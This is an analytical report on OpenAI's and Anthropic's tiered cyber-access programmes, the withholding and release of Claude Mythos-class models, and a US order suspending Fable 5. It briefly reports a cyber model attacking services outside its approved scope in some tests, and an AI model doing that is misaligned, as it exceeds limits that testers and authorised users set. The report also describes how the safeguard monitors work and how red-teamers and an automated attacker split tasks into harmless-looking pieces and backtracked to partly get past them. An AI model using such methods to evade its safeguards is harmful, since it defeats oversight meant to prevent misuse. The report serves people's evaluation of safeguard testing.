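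In April OpenAI added higher tiers. Its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) said that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". It named 17 organisations that had signed up, eight of them banks or other financial firms. OpenAI gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes so they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

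By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards to review and patch code. Verified defenders had fewer interruptions when they analysed malware or checked whether a reported flaw was real. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for authorised attacks, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its systems. Approval for the middle level did not include access to the highest.

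On 10 August, OpenAI replaced the two upper access levels with Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak is OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme. Blue removed the classifiers that screened requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model. It did not change Sol itself, which OpenAI had trained to refuse some requests, including requests to attack systems in live use. Red customers could use GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer of them.

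OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, above GPT-5.6-Cyber's rating of High. The second version of the Preparedness Framework had set no standard for releasing a Critical model, so outsiders had nothing to check this release against.

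The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI added stricter identity and account checks, more frequent check-ins with the company during high-risk requests, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model. Customers also have to connect from approved internet addresses.

| Access in November 2026 | Who could apply | What it unlocked |
|---|---|---|
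| Standard | Any customer | General-purpose models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers, with separate approval | OpenAI's most capable cybersecurity model |

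Several of OpenAI's newer models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and both versions of Astra) kept their ordinary safeguards for Blue customers. OpenAI had not promised these customers the same treatment on each new model. It said it was working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to them but gave no date.

In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could not apply for Red, though OpenAI said some might have it as an exception.

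Some qualified defenders could still be unable to afford access. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Priority goes to essential services, governments, banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*. This partly answers the Lawfare criticism that such programmes had no concrete plan for protecting the organisations most in need. However, a water company with no security staff may need someone to fix its security flaws more than it needs subsidised help finding them.

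### Anthropic's cyber programme

Until October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access and did not include the company's most capable models. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into two groups. The company would not unblock work with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, for any applicant. It would consider exceptions for "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting a flaw or building tools for authorised attacks.

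Anthropic had also said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intended to offer "Mythos-class capabilities to many more organizations" for specific defensive tasks. Project Glasswing was the small group that first received Claude Mythos Preview. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a version of the verification programme that included Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore did what it had said it would, although the earlier statement named no date or test result that would have obliged it to widen access.

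The new programme has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

- Defense Access is for incident response, malware analysis and checking flaws. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access is for penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. Anthropic's target is two weeks, but in December it said that demand was making reviews slower.
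- Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. The limit is 25 users, and Anthropic sets no target for a decision.

An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one can use the lower tier while Anthropic finishes its review. Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access. A power company that wants to find and fix weaknesses would normally apply for Defense Access, while a specialist team that tests power-grid controls by attacking them might need the highest tier.

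No tier permits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data, or attacks that knock a service offline. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block approved users' legitimate work while it adjusts them.

### Claude Security and the life sciences

Some customers can use a Mythos model through a product with a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced on 21 August that Claude Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes Claude Security as a public beta that scans code for Claude Enterprise customers.

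eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* explains that eligible customers connect the code repositories they want Claude to assess, and the scans count towards their existing usage allowance. This approach restricts what the model is used for more than who uses it. It could suit a company that wants to find flaws in its own software, but a penetration tester who has to attack a running network would need broader access.

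Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life sciences researchers to apply for advanced capabilities through a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity does not lift the biology safeguards, which Anthropic keeps on in every tier of the cyber programme. A vaccine laboratory that wanted help with both a virus experiment and its network security would need to handle the two separately.

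### What members agree to

The two cyber programmes have similar rules about who may use the model and what users may attack, but differ in how they treat data and rejected applicants.

| Term | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Serving outside customers | Only through a separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |
| Systems a member may test | Its own, or others with explicit authorisation | Its own, or others under bug bounty rules; client work needs separate approval |
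| Data retention | A separate matter; approval does not include zero retention | Compulsory, with some exemptions |
| Grounds for removal | Usage and cyber-abuse policies apply; no separate list | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies, or serving customers without approval |
| Notice before removal | No promise | No promise |
| After a rejection | No retries or appeals, as of August | New application after seven days |

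Both companies have good reason to restrict resale. If an approved security firm could let its customers prompt the model, the developer would have checked the firm but not the people asking for exploits. OpenAI bans members from reselling access or building it into a product for outsiders, but its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* makes an exception for approved partners, who can use the models in security products and services.

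Anthropic distinguishes between the ways a security firm can use Claude for its customers. In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and give the customer a finished report or corrected code. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use the firm's software but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepted applications for managed services in October, and by December it also accepted them for constrained products with Defense Access. It had not yet opened applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

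Retaining customers' data gives a developer more evidence for catching members who misuse the model, but it also creates a security risk. A security team may have to give the model code that contains an unpatched flaw, and an attacker could steal any copy stored elsewhere. Anthropic exempts some organisations from retention and plans to let eligible customers store the data in cloud services they control. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Cyber customers who use zero retention to set up a feature called Private Safety Processing.

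### What an applicant can check

Anthropic gives penetration-testing firms unusually concrete evidence to collect for Red Team Access. A firm needs one of four things in its own name:

- authority to issue the standard identification numbers for software flaws, known as CVEs
- recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number
- full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams
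- a recognised testing accreditation.

A smaller firm without any of these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work with private details removed. Without this option, new firms might need a record of difficult work before they could get the tools to do it. In-house teams must show, among other things, that someone with authority over a system approves each test in advance.

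Applicants, such as hospitals, can also compare their own practice with the security rules before they apply. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices controlled by the organisation, and sign-in methods that resist phishing. But Anthropic warns that matching one of its descriptions does not guarantee approval, so the list is more useful for identifying what would disqualify an applicant than for predicting approval.

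OpenAI's criteria are looser. The company considers identity, trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A researcher can buy a security key and prove their age, but cannot know how much OpenAI thinks their work would strengthen that ecosystem. A contract does not guarantee access.

Eligibility can also depend on political and legal judgements. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considered an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share its access. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The December version omits this explanation, so applicants cannot tell from it whether those factors still count.

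For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation "in collaboration with the US government". It does not explain how the government assesses applicants or whether officials can veto one. A European grid operator could therefore meet every published security requirement and still be unable to estimate its chances of approval. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without new approval for current models.

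Some discretion in granting access is defensible. If a developer published an exact checklist and approved everyone who met it, an attacker could qualify by registering a company, waiting a year and hiring two certified testers. A reviewer with discretion might notice that the company had no real clients. But that reviewer could also turn away an unfamiliar but honest applicant, who may never learn why.

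### How members can lose access

OpenAI removed Blue access from some individuals in August after correcting a fault in its verification process. It called the problem "our error", apologised, and emailed affected users to explain how to reapply. However, it judged them under its current requirements and did not guarantee that they would regain access. Users could therefore lose access without having broken a rule, and might have to meet stricter requirements to get it back.

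At the time, OpenAI's verification system did not allow retries or appeals, and support staff could not overturn a result or explain it in detail. The emailed invitation was an exception. Users could contact support about a technical failure or a clearly defensive request that OpenAI had blocked, but this did not help someone who had simply failed the check.

Anthropic's July terms were more generous on this point. The company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and provided a form for reports and appeals. In December it told unsuccessful applicants that they could reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. The wait is short, but applicants may not know which evidence was too weak.

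Anthropic has also changed its wording on removing access. In October it wrote only that it might "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". By December it said it could do so at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it saw activity that violated its policies. The new wording adds a ground for removal, but Anthropic still decides whether a violation occurred, and it promised a warning or a hearing in neither version.

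A member who is using the model to attack a hospital should lose access immediately, because notice would give them time to finish. This reasoning does not apply when a developer closes an account because it has changed its mind about the member's line of business. Terms could provide for immediate suspension in emergencies and notice in other cases, but neither company has written that distinction into its programme.

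The clearest triggers for losing access are technical. If an Anthropic customer exceeds the user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access, all its workspaces lose that access until it is back under the limit. From 15 December, Defense Access users must adopt phishing-resistant sign-in and stop using API keys, the long passwords that programs use to connect to Claude. Administrators can see in the control panel which workspaces do not meet the requirements.

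OpenAI set a similar deadline for individuals to adopt physical security keys. In August it gave the date as 1 September, but its later terms give existing users until 1 October. The extension may have spared people who could not get a key in time, but it also shows that a developer can easily move a deadline it has set for others. Customers who still use GPT-5.5-Cyber through OpenAI's API have a firmer date to plan around, because OpenAI has said it will remove the model on 1 February 2027.

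### Are defenders worse off than attackers?

An attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards without an identity check or permission to test a particular system. Some security researchers therefore argue that the limits on Blue leave defenders at a disadvantage, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had also reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

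OpenAI's own figures support part of the complaint. The company tested how often models answered requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 percent of these requests with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, answered 95.0 percent.

A later test on a set of tasks called RemoteExploitBench produced an even wider gap. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra under Blue refused all of them. Blue customers have only the standard version of Astra, which helps explain the refusals.

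These tests cover the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red, so they provide little evidence about defenders who mainly review code or investigate break-ins. They measure whether a model answers or completes a task, but do not compare Blue with an unrestricted open-weight model. If the open model is much weaker, it may comply with an attacker's request but write code that does not work.

OpenAI accepts much of the premise. When it launched the programme in February, it wrote that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and cited this as a reason to give defenders its best models first. In August it acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment, but considered broad access for defenders crucial. It recommends Blue as a starting point and directs teams that need to write exploits to Red. This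 general case for tiered access doesn't fully answer the researchers' objection.

The objection seems strongest for independent researchers. A software company may ignore a report until someone proves that an attacker can exploit the flaw, and independent researchers cannot apply for the OpenAI tier best suited to producing that proof. Anthropic's Defense Access suits them somewhat better because it includes Mythos models and covers checking whether flaws are real, but developing exploits still requires Red Team Access, which is only for organisations.

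Opening Red to any individual with a passport would help these researchers but also let in attackers willing to show one. A narrower option is to accept only individuals with a public record of finding and responsibly reporting flaws. Anthropic already treats a recent CVE credit as useful evidence from a firm, and it could be just as informative about a person.

### What participants have done

OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Most of the public results come from the company itself, which has a reason to publish mainly the successful ones.

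NATO is among the heaviest known users. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, counting both input and output. This figure does not measure how many attacks the models have helped NATO prevent.

Results from European agencies are easier to assess. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software used across EU institutions, and the developers have published fixes for all four. ENISA and CERT-EU, which responds to attacks on EU institutions, also described a review of 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent, or about 84, as genuine. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the review also used other companies' models, so the result can't be attributed to Daybreak alone.

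In Poland, the national response team CERT Polska used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik RouterOS, software that runs network equipment. Researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed, which is better evidence of a benefit than a count of flaws.

Private firms have reported gains too. In a statement published by OpenAI, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over weeks of on-and-off attempts. The industrial security company Dragos tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where the model found two previously unknown flaws in engineering software. An attacker could have used the flaws to expose the settings that control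 when circuit breakers trip. OpenAI adjusted the model's safeguards after the test.

OpenAI also measured whether GPT-6 Cyber stayed within the limits that testers set. Without special instructions, it attacked services outside the approved scope in 0.07 percent of tests, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. This matters for verified access because an honest user with permission to test one system can still cause harm if the model attacks another.

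OpenAI's own searches for flaws have been larger than any its customers have reported. The company says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and wrote working exploits for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit.

Accounts differ on how many of these flaws are fixed. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that the owners had patched all of them. ETV Bharat reports in more detail that OpenAI had sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. The second account is more plausible for a project with hundreds of flaws. Until the maintainers finish, anyone with a similar model could find the same flaws.

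## Claude Mythos Preview, withheld until safeguards were ready

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to roughly 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing and withheld it from everyone else. The model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, and many were still unpatched. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before it could release models this capable to all its customers. Nine weeks later, it announced that the safeguards were good enough.

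### What the model could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after the company had spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. It had not taken this precaution with any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic based its decision to limit access on these findings.

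Anthropic described three of the finds in its announcement on 7 April, after the software's maintainers had fixed them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

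Mythos Preview was also unusually good at turning flaws into working attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a test in which the company gave models a set of crashes from the Firefox browser and asked them to build an exploit from one. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8 percent of attempts, compared with 8.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released to the public in late May. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so a real attack would have been harder.

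The UK's AI Security Institute found similar strengths. Mythos Preview was the only model to complete the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulations had no human defenders and recorded alarms without acting on them.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Sam Altman, who runs its competitor OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. But Mozilla said it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. This outside evidence suggests that attackers would have wanted the model, though it doesn't prove that a general release would have been dangerous.

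### The condition Anthropic stated

Anthropic wrote on 7 April that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Its "eventual goal" was for all its users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class" models safely. It said this required progress in developing "cybersecurity (and other) safeguards" that could detect and block the model's most harmful answers.

Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview widely, and it made wider release of later models with similar ability conditional on progress on safeguards. It did not say how much progress it needed, what evidence would show it, or who would judge, and it gave no date. Because wider release was only a goal, Anthropic could have kept its word without ever releasing such a model. It could also have cited almost any improvement as progress.

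Anthropic said it would first launch the new safeguards with an upcoming Claude Opus model, where a failure would do less harm. This part of the plan was easier to check, and Anthropic carried it out. Unlike Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both had safeguards that blocked some cyber requests.

### A restriction the framework did not require

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the April system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the model's potential to help people make known or new chemical and biological weapons, to act on misaligned goals, and to automate research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The system card covered the model's hacking ability separately.

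Anthropic's SB 53 document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover cyberattacks. It has two tiers:

- A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack but still depends on people to complete a large operation.
- A Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself, develop new methods and adapt to stay inside a target.

In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5, a slightly stronger model than Mythos Preview, in Tier 1. Anthropic wrote that it had "chosen to deploy additional mitigations" because the model had performed so well in tests.

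The rating is defensible, since finding a flaw is only one part of a cyberattack. But Anthropic's highest cyber tier therefore did not cover the danger that led it to hold back a model for the first time since it rewrote its policy. The restriction was voluntary, and neither framework contained a test for when to end it. A company that restricts a model voluntarily can act before its rules cover a danger, as seems to have happened here, but it can also lift the restriction without breaking a rule.

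The Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the new model's risks. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that it missed the deadline. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April and said the same day that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The complaint appears to depend on whether that early use counted as deployment. Even if the complaint is right, Anthropic's breach was publishing late, and the policy would still have allowed a general release.

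### How Anthropic chose the partners

Anthropic began Project Glasswing with 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, on their own systems and on open-source software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

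Anthropic's general reason for choosing these organisations was that attackers could reach a very large number of people through their software. Anthropic published no scoring system, and its announcement gave no way to apply except through a programme for open-source maintainers. A company left out of the first group could not tell whether Anthropic had rejected it or never considered it.

Anthropic's criteria for choosing partners became somewhat clearer on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries to the project. It wrote that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had been poorly represented in April. Many were vendors whose software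 other organisations, including governments, rely on.

Choosing vendors makes sense when places are scarce. If the maker of a hospital records system finds and fixes a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, including those with no security staff. But a small hospital could not qualify for access itself under such a standard, and it still has to install the update.

The 100 million figure is also hard to check. Anthropic did not publish how it made the estimates, and the figure covered "most" partners, so it was not a minimum. New organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access, but the post did not list them. Applicants could tell from the criteria who Anthropic wanted in the programme, but they could not predict whether they would be accepted.

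By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Anthropic wrote that the main difficulty had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws, so more access to the model would not help a software maintainer who already had too many reports to read. It still expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need advanced cyber tools, while Project Glasswing had about 200 members.

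Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, each month that Anthropic withheld its model left most defenders with less time to prepare.

### Users Anthropic had not approved

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the programme. Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter and on documents it had seen.

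According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of Bloomberg's account, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group had used the model regularly since then, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Anthropic had found no evidence that the incident affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The company neither confirmed nor denied in these statements that the group had used the model, but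 Bloomberg's documents support the report fairly strongly.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but gave no direct evidence.

Anthropic had made general release conditional on safeguards that block dangerous answers, but it had not said what it would do if unauthorized people gained access to the restricted version. The security requirements it announced in June for new partners addressed part of that risk. They would not have stopped this group, which reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own vendors.

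### The White House's objection

At the end of April, the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more organisations use the model. *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, by Lowenkron and Anderson, reports that members of the administration disagreed with the plan to give access to roughly 70 companies and organisations. An administration official told Bloomberg this anonymously, but the Wall Street Journal had already reported the objection from its own sources.

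The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives the number as 120 companies. The two figures are compatible if the 70 would have joined the 50 or so existing partners.

One of officials' reported concerns was that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to serve more users without making the model less useful to the government. A White House official told the Journal that the administration was also balancing innovation and security. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg.

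Five weeks later Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as in the plan officials had opposed. It said it had first spent several weeks working closely with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. This suggests that Anthropic and the officials reached some agreement, though Anthropic did not say whether the officials had withdrawn their objection or what had changed. In its April announcement, Anthropic had said it was in discussions with officials but had not made wider access depend on their consent.

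### One week in June

Anthropic described its progress on safeguards four times between April and June, and the wording changed each time.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic wrote about releasing Mythos-class models to everyone |
|---|---|
| 7 April | It needed to "make progress" on safeguards |
| 28 May | It needed stronger cyber safeguards, was making "swift progress", and expected a release "in the coming weeks" |
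| 2 June | It needed "highly robust safeguards" that it had "yet to develop" |
| 9 June | Its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" |

Anthropic made the May statement in its announcement of Opus 4.8, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) covered it the same day. In its June statement that it had not developed the safeguards, Anthropic added that, to its knowledge, no other AI developer had either.

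On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards lifted. The model was better than Mythos Preview at some of the work that had worried Anthropic in April. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4 percent of attempts. The case for releasing Fable 5 therefore depended on its safeguards, since the underlying model was no less dangerous than Mythos Preview.

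In the launch post, Anthropic said it had hoped in April to release such models once it had safeguards "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse". This condition is stricter than the one it had published, which required only progress. It is also a fairer standard for judging the release, because Anthropic chose it.

### How the safeguards worked

A small monitoring system reads the model's internal activity in every conversation. If it finds something suspicious, a separate AI model examines the exchange and helps decide whether to block it. If the exchange is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead in Anthropic's apps, and the user receives a notice. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 receive a refusal by default.

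Anthropic deliberately set the system to block too much. In cybersecurity it covered many tasks that defenders also perform. In biology and chemistry it sent most requests to Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked harmful. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of sessions never triggered a switch, though biologists would trigger one far more often than most users.

Anthropic also began keeping customers' data from Mythos-class models for 30 days so it could look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread across many requests. This applied even to business customers, and the company promised not to train new models on the data.

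### What the tests found

Several outside groups attacked the cyber safeguards before launch. Many of them tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5 itself. The results below come from Anthropic's system card, which included the UK institute's own summary of its findings.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then parts of longer attacks |
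| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for simple tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | A working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's safeguards or a close copy | About 20 hours | Failed to get ransomware |
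| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Completed none of the tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could spend up to 400 turns of conversation on a task, backtrack when the safeguards blocked it, and split the work into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 73 percent of a set of short tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5, whose safeguards were a large improvement over those Anthropic had tried on its Opus models. Some of the tasks were very simple, so the 5 percent completed with Fable 5 may not mean much.

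The UK institute's result is the most informative because the institute chose its own methods and attacked the final safeguards. Its testers needed only a few hours to get answers about finding and exploiting flaws. They could not reliably make Fable 5 complete a long attack, but they were working on changes that might make that possible. The institute said it had little time for testing and warned against comparing the results with its tests of other models. Its much quicker universal jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore not evidence that Fable 5 was safer.

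The unnamed partner's perfect score is consistent with this finding because that partner used jailbreaks that were already public. A determined attacker can invent a new one, as the institute did.

The launch post made the evidence sound somewhat stronger than the system card did. Anthropic wrote in the post that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. It explained in the system card that this figure was an estimate for the public bounty, in which people attacked Opus 4.8. Participants also could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might. To its credit, Anthropic published these limits on launch day and mentioned the UK institute's progress in the launch post.

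The launch post gave no comparable jailbreak results for biology, although the April condition had mentioned "other" safeguards. Anthropic had reason to take biology seriously after an exercise in which six biologists using Mythos 5 each worked with an AI specialist on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert outperformed all three teams that had one. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, but Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that the model might substitute for rare expertise. Blocking most biology requests was a crude response to that risk, but it was probably harder to get around than a narrow block.

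### Who decided, and by what standard

Anthropic made the decision itself. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, research and labs, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company had run internal evaluations, internal red-teaming and outside adversarial tests before the release. Outside results informed the decision, but Anthropic did not say that any tester had to approve it. The UK institute was still testing when Fable 5 went on sale.

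Anthropic also had not published a pass mark for its safeguards before launch. It could have said in April, for example, that it would release a model after three named testers had each searched for two weeks without finding a universal jailbreak. Outsiders would then have known on 9 June that the condition had not been met.

The nearest thing to a standard appeared in the launch-day system card, where Anthropic wrote that it expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It acknowledged that they were not perfect and said it aimed to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could catch them before people used them at scale. Whether the safeguards met even this standard depends on what counts as a failure. The UK institute got parts of an attack in a little over two days, but neither it nor Trajectory Labs found a jailbreak that unlocked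 everything.

Penn gave a simpler explanation in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). She said the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place", a claim outsiders had no way to check.

Anthropic was much more specific about subscriptions. Fable 5 would be part of its paid plans until 22 June, after which subscribers would need to buy usage credits. Anthropic reserved the right to extend the period if it had enough computing capacity. Customers could check whether Anthropic kept to the date.

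### Two ways to read that week

A critic could say that Anthropic lowered its standard to get a product out. On 2 June it said that nobody had built the necessary safeguards, and a week later it started selling the model with outside tests unfinished. In May, before it had all the results, it had told customers to expect a release within weeks. Nolan notes that the company confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to release it.

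The more favourable account is that the safeguards were nearly finished on 2 June, and Anthropic meant that it had not yet shown they were strong enough. The bug bounty figures support this. They run to 5 June, and participants are very unlikely to have made 100,000 attempts in three days, so an early version of the safeguards almost certainly existed before the 2 June post. Anthropic had spent two months testing safeguards on its Opus models, and results from that week could have increased its confidence.

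Anthropic may also have decided to solve an easier problem. In its 2 June post, it wrote that safeguards had to be both strong and precise, which it called a major challenge, but Fable 5's safeguards gave up much of the precision. A company can build strong safeguards sooner if it is willing to block legitimate biologists and security researchers, and Anthropic said it had made this choice to release the model quickly.

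The favourable account explains the speed better, since a company could hardly build and test such a system in seven days. The wording on 2 June was still misleading, because "yet to develop" would lead most readers to think release was a long way off, when Anthropic was probably already testing the safeguards it was about to launch. A security team that read only that post would have had little reason to prepare for the release a week later, while one that had read the May announcement would have expected it.

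Because of the condition, Anthropic gave customers a version with much stronger safeguards than Opus 4.8 had and kept the unrestricted version for selected partners. But the condition did not determine the release date, because Anthropic decided at the time what counted as "robust enough". The UK institute's first attack defeated the safeguards within hours, so they might have failed a stricter test. They could also have passed a looser one in May.

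Anthropic was no clearer about what would make it withdraw Fable 5. It said that if someone published a universal jailbreak, it would "move quickly" to update its defenses, but it did not promise to suspend the model in the meantime. The US government soon ordered a suspension.

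## Claude Fable 5 and the government order that withdrew it

The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after customers began using it. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 unless the government granted a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. Neither the company nor the government had published a rule on what finding would justify withdrawing a model already on sale, so they argued about the standard after Fable 5 had been switched off.

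### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order took effect immediately and applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a credit card do not show whether someone is a US citizen. The Miami Herald reported that the government's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

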